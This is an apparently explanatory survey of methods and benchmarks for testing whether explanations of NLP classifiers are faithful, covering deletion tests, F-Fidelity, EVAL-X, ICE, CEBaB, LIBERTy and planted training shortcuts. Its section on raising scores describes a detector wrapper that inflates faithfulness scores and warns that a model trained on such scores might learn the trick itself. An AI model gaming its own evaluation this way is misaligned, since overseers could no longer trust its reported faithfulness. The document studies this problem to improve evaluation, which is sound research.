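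The damage also depends on how an evaluator removes the words. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two datasets. They removed the same randomly chosen words in five different ways and compared the models' accuracy, so any difference came from the removal method. Using a mask token and making the network's attention skip the words did the least harm. For RoBERTa on film-review sentences, cutting words out of the text, as ERASER does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than skipping them. For BERT on the same sentences, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using a mask token.

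### Attempts to repair the test

An early fix, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), was to retrain the model. Researchers remove the top-scoring parts of every training and test example, train a new model on what is left and measure how far its accuracy falls. Incomplete inputs are normal for the new model, but as Hsia and colleagues point out, the new model is not the one whose outputs needed explaining. Also, if several words carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

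In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) describe two more drawbacks of retraining. It takes a lot of computation, because every attribution method needs its own new model. The pattern of gaps can also reveal the label. For example, if a method always removed the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, the new model could learn to predict the label from the position of the gap.

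Hase and colleagues instead train the explained model to handle missing words, by adding a second copy of each training text with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but made the model up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts. Many faithfulness scores got worse. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ and from 0.34 to 0.22 on FEVER. Their explanation is that when a model hasn't been trained on incomplete texts, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme, so the earlier scores were too high. The scores could also have fallen partly because a model trained differently relies on different words.

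*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains RoBERTa in a similar way and finds no loss of performance on 16 datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness, under which a test that alters the input is valid only if the model's training covered that kind of alteration. This approach suits developers who are already training a model, but doesn't help auditors who have to test someone else's finished model.

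F-Fidelity, by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with words removed at random. These removals don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak the label, and one copy is enough to test every attribution method. The test removes a random part of the rationale, but never a larger share of the input than was removed during fine-tuning.

To check whether this works, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the scores from an existing attribution method. A good measure should rank the noisier explanations lower. On images, plain removal sometimes ranked them in almost the reverse order. On two text datasets, its ranking was nearly perfect, and F-Fidelity did no better. They conclude that many language models still work well when words are missing, and that simple measures are preferable for these models. But the test was easy because the explanations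 differed only in how much noise they contained. It doesn't show that plain removal can correctly rank two different methods, such as attention and LIME.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure faithfulness, researchers can look for good explanations by searching directly for the words that score best. Hase and colleagues tried several such searches, the simplest of which drew random sets of words and kept the best-scoring set. With the same amount of computation, usually 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. It is unclear whether its explanations were also more faithful, because a search for the best score may pick words that score well only because the measure is flawed.

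Hsia and colleagues show how large such a flaw can be. They left the explanations unchanged and altered only the model's behaviour on incomplete texts. For film reviews, their procedure was as follows:

1. They took a trained classifier and an attribution method, and treated the top-scoring 10% of the words in each review as the rationale.
2. From every training review they made two more texts, one with only the rationale and one with everything except the rationale.
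3. They trained a second model, the detector, to tell complete reviews, rationales and leftovers apart. For the two kinds of incomplete text, the detector also had to identify the label that the classifier had predicted.
4. They combined the detector and the classifier in a wrapper. When the detector identifies a complete review, the wrapper passes it to the classifier as usual.
5. When the detector identifies a rationale, the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in the predicted label. When it identifies a leftover text, the wrapper reports a confidence of 0.

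In their illustration, a classifier is 0.7 confident that a review is positive and 0.4 confident without the rationale, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for this review. The table shows how the wrapper changed average comprehensiveness on real film reviews.

| Source of word scores | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
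|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 on complete reviews stayed at 92.4, and its predictions and highlighted words did not change. Yet random highlights with the wrapper scored much higher than LIME without it. Sufficiency changed less, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when given only the rationale. The detector's accuracy on film reviews was between 85.0% and 93.7%, so a better one could have raised the scores further.

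This trick does not affect a comparison of attention with LIME on an ordinary classifier, which has no detector because building one takes deliberate work. But a high score does not prove faithfulness when the people reporting it also control the model. A public ranking in which teams submit their own models would be open to this trick. Training a model to maximise its own faithfulness score would also be risky, because the model might learn a similar trick without anyone intending it.

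A benchmark can stop teams from using a wrapper by supplying a fixed model, but they could still search for high-scoring words. Hsia and colleagues argue that a serious effort to raise a benchmark's score should bring real technical progress, and that these two measures fail this requirement.

### When the choice of words gives away the label

Some systems use one component to select words and another to predict the label from them. When developers train the two together, the selector can learn to predict the label itself and encode it in its selection, for example by choosing a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows this happening with handwritten digits. One such system identified 96% of the digits correctly from a single pixel, because the pixel's position revealed the digit.

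Their test for this problem, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator model on inputs with about half of the features missing at random. These gaps have nothing to do with the label, so the evaluator can't learn the selector's code. It then predicts the label from the selected features alone. If it is much less accurate than the original system, the selector was probably using a code.

Hsia and colleagues found a simple way to pass this test. They calculated how much more often each word occurs in reviews with one label than in reviews with the other. After the classifier labeled a review, they selected the ten words in it that were most typical of that label. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with these words, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues counted only a drop of more than 10% as a sign of a code. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4%. The selected words are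 reasonable evidence for the label, but they were chosen without examining how the classifier had reached its prediction.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes more precisely what EVAL-X can detect. It defines an explanation as encoding the label if knowing which words were chosen reveals more about the label than the words alone do. The paper proves that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode the label. But when explanations have to be short, that score may be unattainable, and an explanation that encodes the label can score higher than one that does not.

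Their example has three values, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which is 0 or 1. When *c* is 1, the label equals *a* 90% of the time. When *c* is 0, the label equals *b* 90% of the time. Suppose a method shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. The value it shows will match the label 90% of the time, although neither *a* nor *b* alone matches the label more than 70% of the time. The extra accuracy comes from *c*, which the method never shows. ROAR still gives this method the best possible score, and EVAL-X scores it higher than a method that always shows *c*, because *c* alone does not help predict the label.

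Something similar can happen in a film review. Suppose the reviewer writes that they had a terrible day and that the film was "not great". A method could use "not great" to work out the label and then highlight "terrible", which suggests the same label but doesn't describe the film. Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, which accounts for how much the selection itself reveals about the label. They prove that it always ranks explanations that encode the label below those that don't. They applied it to explanations that large language models generated for the sentiment of film reviews, and found that some encoded the label.

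### Comparing the rationale with random words

Even when nobody is gaming a score, it is hard to interpret without knowing how well arbitrary words would have scored. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) makes this comparison for every text. It also alters each text in two ways to check whether the result depends on the type of alteration.

Their basic measure is normalized score retention (NSR), the share of the model's original confidence that survives when only the rationale is left intact:

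NSR = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s(x) is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, s(r) is the score when only the rationale is intact, and s(∅) is the score for an empty text, which measures how strongly the model favours the label without any evidence. An NSR of 1 means the rationale preserves the full-text score, and 0 means it does no better than an empty text.

In Basu and Chakraborty's worked example, the text is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model scores "positive" at 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. Deletion removes the words outside the rationale. Replacement, which they call retrieval infill, swaps those words for words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that strongly suggest a label.

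| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

To find the win rate, they draw 50 random sets with the same number of words as the rationale and calculate the NSR of each. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beats, here 46 of 50 under deletion. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and "anti-faithful" below 50%. (They label the 68% in their example weakly faithful, although it is above their own threshold for faithful.)

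A single text provides little evidence. The p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance, is one plus the number of random sets that match or beat the rationale, divided by 51. It is 5/51 (about 0.10) for the deletion result and 17/51 (about 0.33) for the replacement result. The main study therefore averages win rates over 500 texts per dataset.

Dividing by s(x) − s(∅) makes the NSR easier to interpret but usually does not change the win rate, because the divisor is the same for the rationale and the random sets. However, if the model favours the label more strongly with an empty text than with the full one, the divisor is negative and the ranking reverses.

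DeYoung and colleagues had already reported average scores for random words, and Sun also uses random sets that match the explanations in size. ICE adds a comparison within each text and a significance test. Comparing equal numbers of words can still be unfair, because some measures alter each word to a degree that depends on its score, so two methods can leave different amounts of information in the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the information loss expected from each method.

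#### What Basu and Chakraborty found

The main study covers seven language models and four tasks: sentiment in short sentences, sentiment in long reviews, inference on e-SNLI sentence pairs, and news topic classification. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients, treating the top 20% of tokens as the rationale. They released the materials as ICEBench, with fixed versions of the datasets so others can repeat the tests.

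In the deletion test, explanations did worse than random words in 18 of 56 settings, and 14 of those 18 involved gradients. In some short sentences, gradients gave the highest score to "a" rather than to the adjectives that expressed the sentiment. However, nine of the 18 may be no worse than chance, because their win rates were at least 45% and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other settings extend up to about five points on either side.

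Changing the way of altering the text sometimes changed the verdict completely. The table shows some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, short sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The gap for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI is 44 points, enough to change the verdict on an explanation from clearly faithful to worse than random. On long reviews the gap mostly went the other way, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review does more damage than replacing the same words. Five of the 28 attention settings crossed the 55% threshold. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap as uncertainty about the explanation. Close agreement, as for Qwen on e-SNLI, is stronger evidence than a high win rate on one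 test.

They also compared win rates with the human marks in e-SNLI for three models, and every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. Each correlation used between 351 and 493 texts, which is too few to rule out a weak relation but enough to make a strong one very unlikely. This supports the view that resemblance to human marks and faithfulness are separate properties, at least for this dataset.

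In another experiment, Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE's verdicts with verdicts based on ERASER's measures, this time removing steps from chains of thought instead of words from inputs. They used ten frontier models and six reasoning tasks. The verdicts disagreed in 44% of the 120 settings. They describe this as disagreement on comprehensiveness, though the 120 settings appear to cover sufficiency as well. In 92% of the disagreements, the explanation passed by ERASER's measure and failed by ICE's. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19%. Removing the chosen steps had a large effect, but removing random steps usually had a larger one.

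The 44% depends partly on the thresholds Basu and Chakraborty chose. They counted a comprehensiveness above 0.5 as a pass, but ERASER has no pass mark, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer passes. They also chose the 55% threshold for win rates themselves.

The main study has other limits. Its models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the word-level results may not hold for the much larger models now in use. One of them, GPT-2, could barely do some of the tasks. In a separate test of different prompts, it labeled 52% of short sentences correctly with the standard prompt, about as many as it would by guessing between two labels. Its attention win rate on those sentences was 72.7% with that prompt and 43.4% with a shorter one.

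Replacing words does not remove the distribution-shift problem either, since "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". But ICE requires no retraining, so an auditor can apply it to a model as deployed if the attribution scores are available, whereas F-Fidelity tests a modified copy. ICE requires about 50 times as much computation as a single score, and Basu and Chakraborty have not yet tested ways of reducing this for larger models.

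## Building the answer key from known causal effects

Deletion tests only work for explanations that pick out words in the input, and they leave broken text behind. An explanation may instead make a claim about a concept, such as that bad acting would have lowered the probability of "positive" by 0.35. To check this, researchers can write a fluent counterfactual (a version of the text with one thing changed) in which the acting is bad. They run the classifier on both versions of the review and compare the actual change in its output with the predicted one.

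Counterfactuals can also replace deletions in tests of word scores. With this approach, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) finds that the performance of attribution methods differs significantly between models fine-tuned for a task and general-purpose models used off the shelf.

### The effect of one change

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) uses a simplified restaurant review as an example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier gives it probabilities of 0.10 for negative, 0.30 for neutral and 0.60 for positive. An editor then changes only the opinion of the food, so the review begins "Terrible lobster, excellent decor", and the probabilities become 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The effect of the edit is the change in each probability, (+0.55, −0.05, −0.50).

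The formal name for this quantity is the individual causal concept effect:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the original text x, and u is the situation that produced the text, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant. The term do(C = c′) means setting the concept C, here the quality of the food, to a new value c′. E is the average over all the reviews the diner might then have written. Nobody can collect all of those, so benchmarks use a single counterfactual x′ and estimate the effect as f(x′) − f(x).

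Deliberately setting one concept in a review, such as food quality, avoids mixing its effect with those of related concepts. Comparing existing reviews that praise the food with others that criticise it would be easier, but restaurants with good food often have good service too, so part of the difference could come from the service.

The explanation method has to predict the effect without seeing the counterfactual. If M is its prediction, its error is

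error = average of dist(f(x′) − f(x), M)

over all the pairs of texts. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance depends on both. The table scores two invented predictions for the lobster review.

| Predicted effect | Cosine | Norm difference | Euclidean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
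| (+0.30, +0.10, −0.40) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| (−0.55, +0.05, +0.50) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.49 | 1.16 |

The second prediction has exactly the right size but the wrong direction, so the norm difference alone would rate it as perfect.

### CEBaB's human-written counterfactuals

CEBaB was the first large benchmark of this kind with natural text. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited them to describe the food, service, ambiance or noise level positively, negatively or not at all, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labeled each text for the four concepts, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. The majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits.

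The ratings also show how a model can differ from people. Changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised a BERT classifier's predicted ratings by 1.42 stars. A faithful explanation of the classifier should reflect the 1.42-star effect, even though the 0.98-star effect better describes how diners respond to service.

Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with a look-up baseline. For the lobster review, the baseline would search for another real review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise. It would then use the classifier's output on that review in place of its output on the counterfactual. The table gives the errors when BERT classifies reviews into five star ratings.

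| Method | Cosine | Norm difference | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner (predicts the output from concept labels) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP (removes a concept from the model's internal state) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP (compares average outputs across reviews) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM (trains a second model to ignore a concept) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
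| TCAV (finds a direction for a concept inside the model) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP (divides credit among concepts) | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Only S-Learner and INLP matched or beat the baseline on any measure, and neither did so on all three. TCAV was no better than random at predicting the direction of an effect, and ConceptSHAP was worse.

These comparisons are not entirely fair, because the methods used different information. The baseline and S-Learner used both the change the editor had made and predicted labels for all four concepts. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM used neither, so their poor scores don't prove that they misdescribe the model's internals. But someone choosing a method for practical use may not care why they scored poorly, since the baseline needs no access to those internals.

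The answer key has weaknesses too. In one pair from a random sample that Abraham and colleagues print, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" CEBaB records this as changing the ambiance from negative to unmentioned, and the majority rating rises from one star to five. The edit reversed the writer's opinion of the whole visit, but a method that predicted a small effect for ambiance would still get a large error.

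Different editors can also produce different effects. CEBaB has 176 pairs of edits made to the same original review with the same goal. Most of these pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating. A one-star difference is modest on a five-star scale, but it is about as large as the average effect of changing the service. Averaging over many reviews reduces this noise, but the effect measured for any single review may be quite inaccurate.

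### LIBERTy's generated counterfactuals

In CEBaB, the counterfactuals are people's guesses about what a diner would have written. Toker and colleagues wanted a process that determines the counterfactual exactly, so in LIBERTy (2026) they built the whole process themselves. It works as follows:

1. For each task, they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each concept to the concepts it influences. An equation gives each concept's value from the values of the concepts that influence it, plus random noise.
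2. They draw the noise at random and calculate all the concept values.
3. They choose a persona, which supplies background details such as a job or a hobby, and a template, which supplies the structure of the text.
4. GPT-4o writes a text from the concept values, persona and template.
5. They set one concept to a new value, keep the noise as it was, and recalculate every concept further along the arrows.
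6. GPT-4o writes a new text from the updated values, with the same persona and template.
7. They run the explained model on both texts. The difference between its outputs is the reference effect.

GPT-4o runs without random sampling, so the same instructions always give the same text. Toker and colleagues found that with sampling, the second text often told an entirely new story, and the change of story would have caused part of the measured effect. The personas and templates make up for the repetitive texts that GPT-4o writes without sampling.

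The fifth step can change much more than one concept. The table shows the job-application equations applied to one applicant, with every noise term set to its average.

| Concept | Original | After changing the age |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 33–44 | 45–55 |
| Education | Bachelor's | Master's |
| Socioeconomic status | Medium | High |
| Work experience | 6–10 years | 11–25 years |
| Volunteering | No | Yes |
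| Certificates | No | Yes |

All of these differences count as part of the effect of age, because in this graph age causes them. This total effect is the right measure for someone asking how the model would have treated this applicant had they been older, with everything that would have followed. A lawyer who suspects age discrimination needs the direct effect, which is the effect of changing the stated age while the qualifications stay the same. Researchers can also use LIBERTy's graphs to estimate direct effects, but its main scores use the total effect.

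The three tasks are below.

| Task | Text | Output | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and a personnel officer | Risk of no, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement in a job application | One of three levels of quality | 998 |

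The texts average 311 to 351 words. Toker and colleagues adapted the workplace violence graph from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In the disease detection graph, the arrows run from the disease to its symptoms, so changing a symptom changes the evidence but not the disease.

#### Scoring the order of effects

LIBERTy's error distance is the mean of the three distances from CEBaB. Its second measure, order-faithfulness, checks whether an explanation ranks two changes in the right order, so it suits methods whose scores have no fixed scale.

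Suppose that, for the lobster review, making the waiter friendly has an effect of (−0.08, −0.17, +0.25). Subtracting this from the effect of the terrible lobster gives (+0.63, +0.12, −0.75). A method predicts (+0.30, +0.10, −0.40) for the lobster and (−0.20, +0.15, +0.05) for the waiter, so its difference is (+0.50, −0.05, −0.45). The signs agree in two of three places, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. Multiplying all the method's predictions by ten would greatly increase its error distance but not change this score. A method that guessed the signs at random would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

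#### Which methods predicted the effects

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. Seven of the eight methods can explain individual texts, and the table gives their averages.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
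| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence vectors | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a pre-trained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing a concept from the internal state (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods work like CEBaB's look-up baseline. They search a set of existing texts for the three most similar ones in which the concept has its new value, and differ in how they define similarity. The best method compares vectors from a DeBERTa model trained on the task itself, such as judging applications.

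Its lead depended on which model it was explaining. Its average error was 0.16 for the fine-tuned DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next best method had 0.52. This is probably because the DeBERTa inside the method and the one it was explaining were trained on the same task with similar texts, so they learned to use similar features. An auditor explaining a large general-purpose model should expect an error closer to 0.48.

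The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, only ranks concepts by their importance across a whole dataset. Toker and colleagues also tested most of the other methods on such rankings, and the fine-tuned matching method again did best overall. But for GPT-4o on CV screening, where work experience, education and race had the largest effects, its top three were education, work experience and age. It missed race, the concept an auditor would most want to find.

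The same pairs of texts can measure how strongly a model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that some language models, such as GPT-4o, react little to demographic concepts, and suggest that the models' developers trained them not to. But in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models.

### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues report that counterfactuals written by a language model gave better explanations than matching did in tests on CEBaB that Gat and colleagues published in 2023. In LIBERTy, the counterfactuals did worse than all five matching methods. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the answer keys. CEBaB's key comes from workers who made small edits to existing reviews, and a language model asked to change what a review says about the food will make much the same edits. A high score on CEBaB may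 therefore reflect skill at imitating human editors. LIBERTy's key comes from a defined process, and a plausible edit doesn't necessarily match what that process would have produced.

Each benchmark seems to favour methods whose texts resemble those in its answer key, whether people wrote the key or a model generated it. In LIBERTy, the matching methods have this advantage because they retrieve texts generated by the same process as the answer key, with the same model and the same kinds of template. The counterfactual generator was a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no exposure to that process.

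Another possible reason is that the two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB's editors held the other concepts constant, while in LIBERTy changing a person's age can also add a master's degree. The prompt given to Gemini listed which other concepts might change, but not by how much. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the generated counterfactuals did worst in disease detection, with an error of 0.67, even though most changes there affect only one symptom, since five of the seven symptoms influence no other concept.

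Toker and colleagues also seem not to have chosen the best prompt. They compared four prompts on CV screening and describe the one they used everywhere else as the best, but in their results it had an average error of 0.57 and another prompt had 0.54. The difference is too small to explain the reversal, since the best matching method had an average error of about 0.28 on the same three models.

The reversal is not universal either. For GPT-4o on CV screening, generated counterfactuals had the lowest error of all the methods, at 0.43.

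### How far to trust a generated answer key

One objection to LIBERTy is that a language model wrote its texts. In response, Toker and colleagues report a check by 13 annotators, who rated the texts above 4.7 out of 5 for fluency and coherence, and the counterfactuals 4.44 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a parallel world. The annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, though only 84.7% in CV screening. Toker and colleagues add that language models write a growing share of the texts that other models read.

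A bigger problem than realism may be that rewriting the whole text can change details unrelated to the concept. In one example from Toker and colleagues, the only intended change is to raise an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium, but the new statement also adds that she has taken opportunities to lead teams. A screening model might well give her a higher score for that. Toker and colleagues would count this as part of the effect, since GPT-4o is part of the process they defined. But a reader who sees "socioeconomic status raised this applicant's score" will not think of leadership experience that GPT-4o added.

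The graphs are assumptions, and some are crude. The education equation gives each racial group a number from 0 to 3 and adds it to the codes for age and gender, which treats race as a scale. Toker and colleagues reply that the graphs do not have to be true, because faithfulness is about the explained model. The model's outputs on the two texts are facts about that model, however the texts were produced.

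This is a good answer to the worry that LIBERTy gets the labour market wrong, but a less convincing defence of the scores. The graph determines what else changes when age changes, so a different graph would give a different answer key for the same model and the same applicant. The ranking of the methods could change too, as it did between CEBaB and LIBERTy. Repeating the tests with several graphs for the same task would show how much the results depend on the choice of graph.

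Both benchmarks also fix their concepts in advance. If a screening model favours a confident tone, an explanation that correctly identifies this has no reference effect to match, because tone is not in the graph. The scores therefore measure how well a method estimates the influence of listed concepts, not whether it can discover an unexpected one. Toker and colleagues defend their focus on concepts on the grounds that decision-makers find them easier to understand than word scores. This supports using concepts but doesn't help determine which ones to include.

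### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the cause themselves, as Bastings and colleagues did with their inserted tokens. Besides the rule with one token per label, they tried two rules with pairs of tokens. In one, a token determines the label only if a second special token is present. In the other, both "#0" and "#1" appear in every text with the shortcut, and whichever comes first determines the label. These are closer to real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough and the order matters.

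If the rule uses k tokens, a method's precision is the share of its k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the rule, averaged over the test texts. The table shows the results for short film-review sentences.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
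| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. Each word's gradient is a list of numbers, which the method has to turn into one score. Using the list's length as a vector found the planted tokens in BERT almost perfectly, while averaging its entries missed more than half of them, perhaps because positive and negative entries cancel out. Earlier researchers had considered the length unsuitable because it can't show whether a word counts for or against the label.

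No method was best for both models. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked well for the LSTM but badly for BERT. Methods that did well on the one-token rule did not always do well on pairs. Anyone using this test to choose a method should therefore run it on their own type of model, with a rule similar to the shortcut they suspect. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once.

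A token that always determines the label is an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted weaker and more natural shortcuts. They made one actor appear only in positive film reviews and another only in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data, and trained GPT-2 on this data. The model still used the rest of the text, but the names strongly influenced its predictions. It labeled 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original actor's name, and 54% when the researchers substituted the name of the actor from the negative reviews.

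The test of explanation methods used 1,000 positive reviews with either the bad actor's name or a random name inserted. A good method should score the bad actor's name clearly higher than the random names. Head-based Token Attribution, a new method, separated the two most clearly, and LIME also separated them better than Integrated Gradients did. The new method needed only one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

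That comparison probably favours the new method, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same planted names. They acknowledge that it may not work as well for other shortcuts. They also warn that when a model processes a review properly, it may store its overall judgement at the final full stop. The method would then give the full stop a high score, although it contains no information about the film.

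## Testing explanations written in sentences

Suppose the classifier that labeled our film review "positive" also writes, "The writer admired the acting and enjoyed the film." The word "admired" does not occur in the review, so an evaluator can't delete it and measure the drop in confidence. The classifier might have based the sentence on "superb", on "smiling" or on the tone of the whole text, and the explanation doesn't show which. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) presents two tests that avoid this problem. One inserts words into the input, and the other builds a new input from the explanation.

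### Inserting a word that changes the answer

If adding a word changes a model's answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. In one e-SNLI example from Atanasova and colleagues, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the researchers insert "blue" before "suit", the model's answer changes to "contradiction", with the explanation "A man is not a tall person." This explanation does not mention "blue", so it is unfaithful by this test.

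The test uses a second model, the editor, trained to suggest short insertions that fit a different label. The editor tried four insertions at each of four random positions in every text, and the test made the same number of attempts with random adjectives and adverbs. The score is the share of all inputs for which some insertion changes the answer and the new explanation doesn't mention that insertion. For one model on CoS-E, the editor changed the answer to 53.83% of the questions, and 86.17% of the new explanations left out the insertion, so the score was 0.5383 × 0.8617, or about 46.4%.

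The test evaluated explanations from four systems built on T5-base, a small language model. With both kinds of insertion, it found unfaithful explanations for 31% to 37% of the inputs in e-SNLI, 49% to 59% in CoS-E, and 43% to 52% in ComVE, where the task is to pick which of two sentences defies common sense.

These figures cover only explanations of changed answers, and they would probably rise if the evaluator tried more positions or words. They therefore do not estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful in general.

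The inserted word may also not be the real reason the answer changed. Adding "blue" might have led the model to give more weight to "tall", in which case an explanation about height would be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but leave the question to later work. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection.

Large language models add another difficulty, because their answers can change for trivial reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can change an output, and that the same model can give different answers and explanations to identical inputs. Few evaluations measure this instability separately. Without that measurement, an evaluator can't tell how many of the changed answers are due to the inserted words.

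The original test also ignores insertions that shift the model's probabilities without changing its answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Noah Siegel and colleagues, 2024) measures how far each insertion shifts the probabilities and correlates this with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Suppose four insertions cause shifts of 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 and 0. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the correlation is 0.93. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.35. An explanation that copied out the whole input would always pass the original test but would gain nothing here, because it would mention influential and unimportant words alike.

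### Turning the explanation into a new input

The other test by Atanasova and colleagues checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the same answer. It resembles ERASER's sufficiency test, except that the evaluator has to construct a text from the explanation. This is possible for e-SNLI because many of its explanations follow templates, such as stating that one sentence is "the same as" another.

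In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is "The people are having a chat before going into the work building." The model labels the pair "neutral" and generates the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The test turns this explanation into a new pair, with the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model predicts that the new premise implies the new hypothesis. The explanation therefore can't account for the original label, which may have depended on the mention of the work building.

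The test covers only some inputs because it relies on templates to rebuild them. Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild at most 45% of the e-SNLI inputs, and found no way to rebuild CoS-E questions. They found unfaithful explanations for 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI inputs and 23% to 40% of ComVE inputs. This gap between the datasets is much wider than in the insertion test, so a benchmark that used only one of the tests would give different results for the same models depending on which one it used.

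Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, use no templates. They give the model an explanation of its decision and have it generate other inputs that fit the explanation. For our film review, it might write ten reviews by people who admired the acting and enjoyed the film. If it then labels some of them negative, the explanation has left out something that matters to the model's decision. Their metric, SCSuff, measures how much is missing.

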